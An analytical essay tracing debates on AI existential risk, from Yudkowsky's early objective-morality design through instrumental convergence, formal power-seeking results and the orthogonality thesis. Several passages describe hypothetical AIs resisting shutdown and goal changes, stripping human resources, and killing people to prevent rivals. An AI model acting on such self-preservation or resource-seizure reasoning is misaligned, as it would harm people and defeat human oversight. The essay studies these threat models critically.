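In 2008 Yudkowsky observed that the argument works equally well if every outcome in the meaningless case has a value of 100 instead of zero. The expected value of an act is then qU(a) + 100(1 − q), and the difference between two acts is still q(U(a) − U(b)). A universe in which everything matters enormously but equally would cancel out too. The zero on a utility scale is arbitrary, like the zero on the Celsius scale, and adding the same number to every outcome doesn't change anyone's preferences. The meaningless case cancels only if every outcome in it is equally good, and assigning them all a value of "zero" doesn't show that they are.

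The outcomes are not all equal for human beings, because people would rather live than die, whether or not some argument would compel every possible mind to agree with them. Suppose there is a probability q that an objective morality exists for a superintelligence to find, and that building one is then worth B. Suppose that otherwise it kills everyone, which is a loss of L by people's own standards. Building is then worth qB − (1 − q)L. If q is one half and the loss is three times as large as the gain, this comes to 0.5B − 1.5B = −B. The cancelling argument leaves out the (1 − q)L term, which makes building a net loss in this example.

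A defender could reply that people's preferences don't matter unless an objective morality justifies them. That is a substantial moral claim, and the arithmetic doesn't support it.

Yudkowsky also found a mistake in his treatment of the case in which life does have meaning. He had thought of "should" as something that makes a mind act, so any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. He had then assumed that people mean the same thing by "right". But a superintelligence might understand exactly what people mean by "right" and have no wish to act on it.

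At least one person had told Yudkowsky something similar at the time. In late 1998 he had dismissed putting survival first as "genetic puppet strings" and said he wanted a goal from pure logic instead. Hughes (1998), in *Singularity of another kind*, replied that human logic comes from the same evolved brain and is just as arbitrary. Hughes would rather keep his existence than lose it to an "arguably greater intelligence", though he had no proof that his life had objective meaning and didn't seem to need any.

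Yudkowsky soon gave up part of the foundation. In March 1999 he said he had "decoupled" his AI's interim goals from objective morality. He wrote in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (Yudkowsky, 1999) that the AI only had to assume that one option in each choice was "most correct". It is hard to see what, other than objective morality, could make an option correct for a mind that has no goals.

### The dispute with Bostrom over starting goals

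In 1998, Yudkowsky opposed giving an AI some concern for people at the start as a precaution in case it found no morality of its own. His "Prime Directive" for programmers was never to allow "arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals" into an AI. The writer Damien Broderick asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would find arbitrary. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: AI Prime Directive*, answered that it would be suicidal to conclude that people could therefore put in any rules they liked. In another post in the thread, he called one proposed rule "slapping your own moral prejudices on the AI" and predicted that it would drive the AI insane.

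Bostrom tried again in February 1999. If superintelligences would discover an objective morality anyway, he asked, why not start them off with respect for human rights? They could change that value later, once they were intelligent enough to know what they were doing. On Yudkowsky's own premises, nothing would be lost if there were an objective morality, because the AI would find it, and people would have some protection if there weren't. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with that outcome, though he would be "a lot happier" if the AI reasoned its way to its goals. He still worried that goals present from the start would conflict with the ones the AI worked out later.

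Two days later, in *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined two AIs that differed only in their goals. "Bostrom's" AI had a built-in goal of maximising joy, while Yudkowsky's had only interim goals. Both had precautions such as "Don't harm humans". He then supposed that each AI redesigned its goal system. Bostrom's might discard its built-in goal as a flaw in the old design, while Yudkowsky's could rebuild its goals from reasons spread throughout its knowledge. He concluded that his design "would have made it with all major precautions and imperatives intact".

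This was a thought experiment about programs that nobody had written, and it began with an admission that weakens its conclusion. Yudkowsky had realised that day that his AI didn't need a goal system, which a week earlier would have taken him "completely by surprise". A designer who could be that wrong about the central part of his own design had no good basis for saying what would survive when an AI redesigned itself.

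### The case for speed

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, to produce weapons that could kill everyone. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) called for building a self-improving AI before that happened, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system and so prevented the singularity for good. By this definition, a superintelligence that killed every human would not have been a failure. He added, however, that most supporters wanted to share the singularity with as many people as possible, and that billions of deaths in a war would probably count as a partial failure.

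In *The Singularitarian Principles*, a manifesto he went on revising until April 2001, Yudkowsky (1999) made the general case against delay. He argued that someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. In his view, waiting wouldn't change those options, but it would condemn people then alive to die of old age. About 150,000 people were dying every day, and he wanted his four grandparents to live to see the upgrade. He also argued that governments strong enough to force a delay would push the research into secret projects, probably run by rogue states or terrorists.

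Yudkowsky's argument from daily deaths is close to the one Bostrom would make in 2026, though Bostrom allows for pauses. Yudkowsky claimed that delay would leave humanity with the same options. That may be true, but their odds could be very different after a delay. His timetable was also wrong, since 2010 passed without a nanotechnological war and humanity had more time than he thought.

He called the upgrade "Apotheosis" and described it as endless growth in mind and character for every human being. The alternative was a "Shiva-Singularity", named after the Hindu god of destruction, in which the superintelligence exterminates humanity. He thought all of humanity might share even this goal, because dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a war, though he admitted it was much less attractive than Apotheosis. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Frequently Asked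 Questions About the Meaning of Life*, had described humanity's role in the cosmos as to "become or create our successors", and a superintelligence that killed its makers would still be their successor.

Yudkowsky insisted that everyone would share the same fate. He wouldn't accept anyone as a "Singularitarian" who wanted godhood for himself and extinction for the rest, and anyone who expected the singularity to exterminate humanity had to expect it to exterminate him too. In December 2001, he complained in *One humanity, all in the same boat* (Yudkowsky, 2001) that he was "sick and tired" of hearing people call the singularity a form of Social Darwinism. A shared fate rules out favouritism, but it doesn't protect people who would rather not take the gamble.

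### A fallback in case life is meaningless

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that his views began to change in 2000, when it struck him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. His answer was that if nothing is right, it isn't right to respect people's preferences either. But he also believed that nobody had a legitimate reason to fight over who built the first superintelligence. That no longer held, because anyone who wanted to live regardless had a reason to oppose his project and support one that would respect their wish.

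He thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, the research organisation set up in July 2000 to build the AI. Atkins would probably prefer not to die even in a meaningless universe, and Yudkowsky felt he owed it to such a generous backer to make the project do what Atkins thought it was doing. So he began to ask how to write a fallback morality into an AI. He thought he was closing a small gap in an otherwise correct theory.

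A post from the time confirms the date and the substance. In *Re: Goals was: Transparency and IP*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that September that programmers could, he now believed, give an AI default goals in case there was no meaning of life. He said he had not believed this two years earlier. Bostrom had proposed nearly the same thing in February 1999. The post doesn't mention Atkins, so his part in the story rests on Yudkowsky's memory.

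He was still very confident. He planned what he called a "Sysop", an AI that would settle conflicts between people and invent nanotechnology so that humans could not interfere with it. He argued that a friendly AI would remove the interference and leave the humans alone, because killing them would defeat its own purpose. He thought he could write its complete instructions immediately if he had to, using some "dangerous shortcuts". His main reason for confidence was that he had the same goal system himself and had moved to the new version without slipping back to the old one. One person's experience of changing his mind is very weak evidence about what an AI would do.

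The fallback grew into Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length plan for making an AI benevolent. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky (2008) remembered it as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". His revised *Singularitarian Principles* support this recollection. In them he still thought it "probably true" that a superintelligence would be super-ethical, but he no longer claimed to know that this meant kindness and love. If there turned out to be no objective good, he would choose Apotheosis.

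The contingency plan made it easier for Yudkowsky to admit a 10% chance that his old theory was mistaken, and then 20%, without having to conclude that the world was doomed. But these small concessions also let him keep the rest of his strategy. In 2008 he thought that he should have stopped and reconsidered everything once he had accepted that AI could be dangerous. Instead he had gone on repeating his old arguments against restricting technology, and had wanted to start programming as soon as the institute had the money.

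### The design that would have killed everyone

By his own account, Yudkowsky's final break came from a science-fiction story he was writing. It involved a physical effect that forced events toward a particular outcome, though it was neither intelligent nor a product of evolution. He had been thinking of human intelligence and natural selection as opposites, and this third example made him look for what all three had in common. He called each of them an optimisation process, meaning anything that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". Such a process needs a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function that ranks the outcomes. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer toward a different future, and Yudkowsky saw nothing that would make it steer toward a good one. In 2001 he hadn't been sure that a superintelligence could turn everything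 within its reach into paperclips, but now he could see how it would.

Then he looked back at his old design and saw that it would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". He thought it would, roughly, have converted everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. He didn't set out the steps in detail, but the 1999 description suggests how it could happen. That AI acts as if some unknown goal has value, so it has a reason to acquire whatever would help with almost any goal, including the atoms in human bodies. If there is no such goal to find, it never uses what it has collected.

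This contradicts his 1999 claim that the precautions would have survived. Neither judgement rests on a working program, and in 2008 he doubted whether the design had been coherent enough to discuss. But the later judgement is more convincing, as a passage from February 1999 helps to show. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI's awareness of possible failure would keep it cautious "until superintelligence is reached and fallibility is no longer an issue." An AI that held back from harming people only because it might be mistaken would have lost that reason just as it became powerful enough to harm everyone.

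He couldn't date this realisation exactly, but he placed it after a paper he had drafted in 2002 and wondered how he had missed something so obvious for six years, which would put it in about 2002 or 2003. One reader thought most of the change had happened about a year earlier than he said, and recalled "intense relief" when *Creating Friendly AI* came out. The reader may have been thinking of the earlier shift toward giving AIs a fallback morality. By May 2004 Yudkowsky (2004) was writing that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "Artificial Intelligence", so he had the idea by then.

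In *Beyond the Reach of God*, Yudkowsky (2008) traced the whole mistake to something less intellectual than the cancelling argument, a "disbelief in the Future's vulnerability": deep down, he had never quite believed that the future could go badly. This doesn't fit his earlier writing very well. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he had said he was willing to accept a painful death for the whole human race as the only reward for his work. He seems not to have taken seriously the possibility that everyone might die for nothing, since every version of extinction he accepted either served some higher good or happened in a universe where nothing mattered.

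Some readers thought he had now become too attached to the new idea. A commenter named Roko objected that not every mind is an optimisation process of this kind, and gave his own as an example. He also said he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become one. Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought of humans as maximisers of expected utility, but "the insight is the insight." If a superintelligence could steer toward any outcome, his old claim that every superintelligence must be ethical was false, because a single possible exception refutes it. Roko's objection bears on the harder question of which kind of mind people would build, and whether it would have any use for those people's atoms.

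## Why an indifferent AI would take what humans need, 2003 to 2026

### From paperclips to atoms

In 1998 Bostrom could not see why anyone would build a superintelligence that turned matter into park benches, but by 2003 he thought somebody might do it by accident. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing an AI's goals and create a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the whole Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The programmers can't fix the mistake because the AI resists any attempt to change its goal, since a different goal would mean fewer paperclips.

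The paper was hopeful on the whole. Bostrom expected a friendly superintelligence to end disease and poverty and to offer people indefinite lifespans. He thought even a tiny share of the benefits might be enough to guarantee someone a very long and very good life. He concluded that people would face the least risk overall if they built a superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible."

Yudkowsky wrote the most quoted version of the same fear in a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk. He said that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of "atoms which it can use for something else." In the notation G + wH, the weight w on human welfare is zero, and people die because using their atoms would increase G.

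Taken literally, the line is a weak argument. All living people together weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, so an AI short of atoms would have little reason to start with people. Farmland, sunlight and a mild climate would be much more valuable to it, and people would die without them. The serious versions of the argument are attempts to explain why almost any AI would want such things.

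### Why different goals lead to the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a March 2008 talk, published as the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot that only wants to win at chess, which he compared to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess." The robot can't win more games once it is switched off, so it would try to stop people from switching it off. It would also break into other machines and copy itself, and it would try to steal resources.

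Each of these behaviours follows from the goal of winning at chess and some facts about the world. A better algorithm improves every future game, so the robot has a strong reason to rewrite itself. A rewrite that changed its goal would harm its play in every future game, so it also has a reason to protect that goal. Space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost any goal, and the goal of winning at chess gives the robot no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

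Omohundro also argued that a self-improving AI would turn itself into a consistent maximiser of expected utility, because an inconsistent agent wastes resources by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever. This step is less secure because, as Bostrom pointed out, an agent may gain little by removing all its inconsistencies if it never meets anyone able to exploit them.

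In 2012 Bostrom gave the wider idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. The thesis is that some intermediate goals would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed survival, keeping the same final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Bostrom thought a superintelligence would have reason to keep acquiring resources even after it had enough computers to run on. Advanced technology would let it turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, spare copies of itself and stronger defences. Getting more resources would also take little effort, since after successfully launching one self-copying probe, the AI could gradually settle much of the reachable universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to defend the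 planet and make better plans for it.

Bostrom allowed that an AI might not find more resources worth the effort if it lacked technology that made them easy to gather, and that one that started late might find rivals had already taken everything. But he thought that humans might well be a threat to an AI whose goal had nothing to do with them, and would certainly be a physical resource. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he saw the outlines of an argument that the "default outcome" of building a superintelligence is an existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom never formulated this argument carefully and hedged most of his claims.

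### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned part of the argument into mathematics. They divide the universe into n regions. At each step, the AI shares out its resources among the regions and acts in each of them, and the resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. When the AI stops, its utility is

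U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. The AI follows whichever strategy makes U largest. It is indifferent to the human region, h, if U_h is the same number whatever happens there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it gives back whatever resources the AI puts in and at some point yields new ones. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later repay it. (Their formal definition is stricter than the example, because the resources have to come back at every step.)

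Let u be the most utility the AI can get outside h without any resources from h. Suppose that a cheap lunch in h would supply the resources for a plan worth b outside h, and that b is greater than u. A strategy that takes nothing from h is worth at most u plus the constant U_h, while the cheap lunch makes possible a strategy worth b plus the same constant. Every optimal strategy therefore takes resources from h.

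If the AI does care what happens in h, but by at most d, the conclusion still holds as long as b is greater than u + d. If the new resources are useless, so the AI can do no better than u, the result is weaker. At least one optimal strategy still takes them, because taking them leaves the AI no worse off.

Suppose there are only two regions. The AI wants paperclips in its own region and can make one from each unit of energy. Its region holds 100 units, so u is 100. If it commits 20 units to harvesting the human region, it gets back those 20 plus another 30 at the next step, and can make 130 paperclips. The table compares this case with four variations.

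| Situation | Value of leaving the human region alone | Value of harvesting it | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits 20 units, gets back 50 | 100 | 130 | Harvests |
| People defend the region: spends 60 units, gets back 50 | 100 | 90 | Leaves it alone |
| As in the first row, but an intact human region is worth 20 paperclips to the AI | 120 | 130 | Harvests |
| As in the first row, but an intact human region is worth 40 paperclips to the AI | 140 | 130 | Leaves it alone |
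| As in the first row, but paperclips beyond the hundredth are worth nothing | 100 | 100 | Either |

The AI is equally indifferent to people in the first two rows, but in the second they survive because taking their region would leave the AI worse off. In the last row, their survival depends on how the AI breaks a tie.

The theorem leaves open how much the AI takes. A single solar panel in an empty desert would satisfy it, and so might a trade with the inhabitants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares address the amount with a toy example in which each region is a row of bits. The AI can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy or use a unit to change a 0 into a 1, and its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with enough 0s to change, the AI burns every bit in the region it is indifferent to, except perhaps one, because it can always use more energy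 and burning takes none.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their model is simple. It gives value only to the final state, so the AI loses nothing by spending time harvesting resources. The AI always finds the best plan, which no real program could do. Regions affect one another only through the AI's resources, so a factory in one can't pollute the next. Benson-Tilsen and Soares still think a sufficiently powerful AI that only roughly maximised its utility would be very likely to strip a region of resources if it could work out how.

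### How people would die

They also estimate that an average square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it contains about 100 million joules of chemical energy, equal to only about ten days of that sunlight. An AI would want the land mainly for things such as solar panels and factories, and people would starve if it covered the farmland.

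Waste heat could do as much damage as taking farmland would. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a similar danger in a comment on Soares (2023), *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thought the by-products of rapid industrialisation were a more plausible threat to people than an AI blocking out the Sun.

Christiano gave no figures for heat, but a rough estimate is possible. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and humanity uses about 20 terawatts, so our waste heat hardly warms the planet. Suppose an AI used 12,000 terawatts from fusion, or from sunlight collected in space. The planet would then have to radiate about 10% more heat. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the surface's absolute temperature would have to rise by a factor of 1.1 to the power of ¼, which is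 about 2.4%, or roughly 7°C. At 120,000 terawatts the warming would be more than 50°C, which would kill nearly everyone.

If energy use grew 30% a year, as the economy does in some of Growiec and Prettner's cases, it would reach 12,000 terawatts in about 24 years. If it doubled every year, it would reach that level in a little over nine years and 120,000 terawatts just over three years later.

The AI could also take sunlight before it reached the Earth. Soares imagines it surrounding the Sun with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would freeze the Earth. The AI would give up very little by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight, but if it had no concern for people, it would need some other reason to leave one.

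Humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, so an indifferent AI might also kill people to prevent a potentially serious rival. Soares thinks that killing them would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them. Christiano disagrees in the case of a very powerful AI, which could keep humanity harmless using far less than a trillionth of its resources. He finds the motive more plausible in a weaker AI that is still fighting for control and may have to carry out its threats.

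Christiano considered war between AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Industrialising a few days sooner would gain AIs as a whole almost nothing, but it could win one of them a much larger share of everything, so neither side could be careful with the climate without risking falling behind. He thought it less likely that an AI would kill people for resources out of pure indifference, mainly because he expected most AIs to care about people at least slightly.

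### Why it might not just leave

In 2016 a reader of the economist Bryan Caplan's blog argued that an indifferent superintelligence might ignore people and move into space, because space has far more matter and energy than Earth and machines don't need air. The reader quoted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expected very intelligent AIs to be interested mostly in one another. Schmidhuber observed that humans are much cleverer than ants but exterminate only the few that invade their homes.

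Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the AI doesn't have to choose between the human region and richer resources elsewhere. Suppose the two-region example also includes an asteroid belt, where the same 20 units of energy would bring in 300 more. The AI would send its first machines there. Afterwards it would have 400 units, and the human region would still offer 30 more for the temporary use of 20. The asteroid belt would only delay the harvest of the human region, unless the machines always had something better to do. That may be true for a while, but machines that can copy themselves would soon be numerous enough to harvest both.

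Leaving would protect people from some of these dangers more than others. An AI that moved its industry off the Earth would no longer need farmland or heat the climate. But it would probably need mines, factories and launch sites on Earth before it could go, so the protection would depend heavily on how early it left. Leaving would not protect people from losing sunlight, because the AI would build its solar collectors in space. The AI might also fear rivals more, since it would leave behind people who knew how to make another superintelligence. In the 1998 discussion, Michael Nielsen suggested that machines might occupy a niche that people don't use. For that to keep people safe, the AI would have to leave early, avoid blocking the Earth's sunlight, and not worry that people would build a rival.

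### Caplan's partial agreement

Someone can accept instrumental convergence and still not worry, as Caplan did. When Yudkowsky challenged him to say which of four claims he denied, Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and wrote "Agree" under instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky had explained that claim with a paperclip maximiser that would make fewer paperclips if it left you alive.

He rejected the third claim, that AIs might improve very rapidly or end up far more capable than people. He said he would be grateful to have self-driving cars before his younger son was old enough to drive, in ten years. He was too cautious about self-driving cars, since driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities well before 2026, but driving a taxi requires far less capability than overpowering humanity.

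He also rejected the conclusion that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. He wrote that no species is automatically nice, so the fact that AI wouldn't be either was a flimsy reason to worry. He found it plausible that some AIs would be dangerous, but only because governments would deliberately make them dangerous, and he was no more afraid of this than of the nasty governments that already exist.

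A commenter called John objected that if Caplan accepted the second claim, dangerous AIs should be easy to make by accident, without a wicked government. The objection seems right if the AI is powerful. A paperclip maximiser of ordinary human ability would be something like an unscrupulous businessman, and the police could deal with it. Caplan's calm therefore depends almost entirely on his doubt that AIs will get far ahead of people. In the example's terms, he expected the harvest to use 60 units and return 50.

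### Would an AI with random goals seek power?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputed the claim that Caplan had accepted. He argued that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because he values his time more than the money and would probably fail. He rejects the reply that getting resources would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. A drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says there would be few is already assuming something about what the superintelligence wants.

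To test the thesis, Gallow imagined a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. Each complete way the world could turn out gets its own value, independent of the others. So in any single choice between two acts, Sia is just as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one act is to wipe out humanity and the other is to take up gardening.

Gallow did find some biases. When there are three or more acts, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In many simple cases she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. In a series of choices she also leans toward acts that give her more choices later. For example, she might be shown five prizes, one a day, and have to take one, which ends the game. If she cares only about which prize she gets, the first has a one in five chance of being her favourite,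 so there is an 80% chance that she waits.

This is different from a bias toward survival. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she survives the roulette, she gets the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with roulette, so if she picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably play. Gallow concludes that the thesis has some truth but is mostly false.

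The weak point in Gallow's argument is that he samples desires at random. A random set of desires may give a high value to a world with a million paperclips and a low value to a world with a million and one. An AI that wanted paperclips would value similar worlds similarly, and extra resources would usually let it reach a better one. According to *Instrumental convergence*, an online reference article, a strategy counts as convergent if it suits most "compactly describable goals", a much narrower class than Gallow's. Real AIs will get their goals from training, and Gallow himself thinks it fair to suppose that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. So his results are good evidence against the claim about "almost any goal whatever", but they don't settle what would follow from the goals people might give an AI by mistake.

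Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also started from random goals but found more support for the thesis. He compared situations by the lotteries an agent can bring about from them, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. One situation gives the agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. Tarsney proved that an agent with random goals is more than 50% likely to choose the situation that gives it more power. If the larger set of lotteries extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will take at least a small risk to get it.

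Survival usually fits this pattern. A destroyed agent has only one lottery, and it could usually have had the same one by surviving and doing nothing. By a theorem of I. J. Good, free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so neither option leaves open everything the other does. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes. The first path leads to a lottery that gives them chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second offers a choice between a lottery of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which is the first path's lottery with two outcomes swapped, and one of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The third outcome has the same chance in every lottery, so an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second takes the first path, and an agent with the opposite preference takes the second. Half of all random agents take each path, so the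 extra option doesn't make the second path more likely to be chosen.

Tarsney shows that in many situations, an agent's options can't be ranked by power without knowing something about its goals. He expects instrumental convergence to predict much more about agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense, because an agent that could bring about almost any lottery over outcomes would have nearly all the options of a weaker one. The thesis is therefore most useful for the AIs that people fear most. Tarsney is still unsure how much weight to give the argument for catastrophe, partly because it is unclear whether removing a tendency to seek power from an AI will be hard.

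Tarsney and Gallow disagree partly because they treat different things as outcomes. Tarsney assumes that an agent can reach the same outcome by different paths and doesn't care which one it takes. Gallow's agent, Sia, can care about the path itself. She might want to calculate the digits of pi and not want to stop to gather atoms, even if gathering them would give her more digits in the end. For a goal like making as many paperclips as possible, Tarsney's assumption seems closer to the truth.

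### How much power, and at whose expense

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objected that even if AIs did tend to seek power, that would be far from enough to show that they would cause a catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he wrote, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argued that people who fear a catastrophe have to show that AIs would want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

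Thorstad found the main result of Benson-Tilsen and Soares plausible but unsurprising. Everyone already knew, he wrote, that AIs "who care not a fig for humanity" won't treat it very well. He thus accepts most of the argument about a purely indifferent AI, but denies that the theorems give us any reason to expect AIs to be indifferent. In the toy example with bits, he points out, the designers choose how much weight the human region gets, and they could easily make it high.

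Benson-Tilsen and Soares had partly anticipated this. If the AI gives the human region a high weight, it fills the region with 1s and burns what is left. That is good for the inhabitants only if they like 1s, so a high weight helps people only if the AI's goal for the region accurately describes what they want.

Thorstad also suggested some simple repairs. The AI could estimate the probability that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by that probability or by its square. In the two-region example, suppose that leaving people alone is worth 100 with a probability of 1, while the harvest is worth 130 with a probability of 0.1. Multiplying by the probability reduces the harvest's value to 13, so the AI leaves people alone. But a harvest worth 10,000 would still be worth 1,000 after the adjustment, and the AI would go ahead. Squaring the probability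 would reduce that value to 100, but the AI would still choose any harvest worth more than 10,000. Thorstad's other suggestion avoids this weakness by ruling out every act whose probability falls below some threshold. It still relies on the AI to estimate honestly what people would think, and on its makers to install the rule correctly.

### Which premises carry the argument

An indifferent AI is dangerous if its goals are so wide-ranging that it can always use more resources. Gallow mentions an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, which would waste time by conquering the world. But a goal that only has to be achieved once can still be dangerous if it is hard to achieve. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, once speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might turn all of Earth into computers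 to speed up its search.

Limiting how many paperclips an AI wants also does not reliably limit the resources it takes. Bostrom considered an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep checking them to raise the probability that there are exactly 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check raises that probability less than the one before, but if the AI has nothing better to do and using resources has no downside for it, it keeps checking and keeps acquiring whatever would help. In the table, the result was a tie because paperclips beyond the hundredth were worth nothing. If the AI had any remaining doubt about the first hundred, it would choose the harvest.

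People could also build in a limit on how hard the AI tries. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon proposed agents that "satisfice", meaning they accept any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubted that this would be safe by itself, because building a powerful maximiser to do the job might well be a good enough plan. They thought other ways of limiting an AI's ambitions were promising, but had found no method that reliably removes the incentive to gather resources. Thorstad's threshold would be another such limit. The AI would not have to love people for any of these to work, but its makers would have to build in whichever one they chose deliberately and correctly.

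The remaining premise is that an AI could take what people need with little effort or risk. This is doubtful for any AI that people can still resist or switch off, and Caplan's case for not worrying depends on it staying doubtful. The premise is much more plausible for a superintelligence with its own factories and no equal rival. Such an AI would leave people the resources they need only if those resources were of no use for its goals or if something in its design stopped it from taking them.

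## Whether greater intelligence would bring moral concern, 2004 to 2026

An AI might spare people without being designed to if it worked out for itself that killing them was wrong. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that more capable AI will also be safer and more moral. The philosopher Leonard Dung gives a historical reason for thinking so in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, a summary of his own paper. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Most leading researchers quickly left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, while much of the German population did not. Perhaps their intelligence helped them see what was wrong.

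The example is weaker than it looks, because many of these scientists were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, which gave them reasons to leave unrelated to intelligence. They were also human beings who cared about other people before they began to reason about politics, whereas an AI might not start with any such concern.

### The three premises

The argument needs three premises. First, there must be moral truths that hold for every mind, whatever it wants (moral realism). Second, a superintelligence must be able to discover them. Third, discovering them must move it to act on them (moral internalism). The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Yudkowsky more or less took it for granted in 1996.

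If there are no such truths, a superintelligence could study ethics forever without finding a new reason to spare anyone. People could still condemn the killing, as Häggström does even though he doubts moral realism, but the AI would not have overlooked a fact.

Moral truths might also exist but be very hard to find. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares them to mathematical truths, and gives humans and AIs "a decent chance" of agreeing if moral truths are real in the same sense. It does not claim certainty, because nobody knows what the moral truths are or how a person or an AI would discover them. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but moral claims have no comparable check. Greater intelligence might therefore help much less in ethics than in mathematics.

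The amoralist, a person who could write excellent ethics papers and feel no pull to behave well, is a problem for the third premise. In the full paper, Dung considers a strong internalism on which nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without some motivation to avoid it. Suppose a superintelligence states that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. A strong internalist would say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, and Dung remarks that "this is not comforting." On this view, intelligence no longer guarantees that an AI makes genuine moral judgements, so the second premise fails instead of the third. Weaker kinds of internalism apply only to some agents, such as those who are psychologically normal, or allow other desires to outweigh moral motivation.

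*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that an AI could have an ethics of its own whichever view of motivation is correct. If so, skill at moral reasoning does not by itself show that an AI would act on its conclusions.

Dung also cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, in which about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 41% toward internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. The survey doesn't show which view is right, but it would be reckless to stake human survival on a combination that most specialists reject.

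### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012, Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the view that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. He pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which nearly every point represents a possible agent. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

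The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers contrasted this with Immanuel Kant's view. On Hume's view, a system could have any values, however intelligent and rational it was. Kant thought that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. According to *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, if Kant was right, people would have less power over a superintelligence's values, but a more rational machine would have better ones. Chalmers leaned toward Hume but was not certain.

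Even on Kant's view, greater intelligence would bring moral concern only if it brought the right kind of rationality. An essay from Oxford University Press (2015) points out that any convergence of this kind would cover only rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values. A machine might lack all of these and still be superb at doing what it was built to do.

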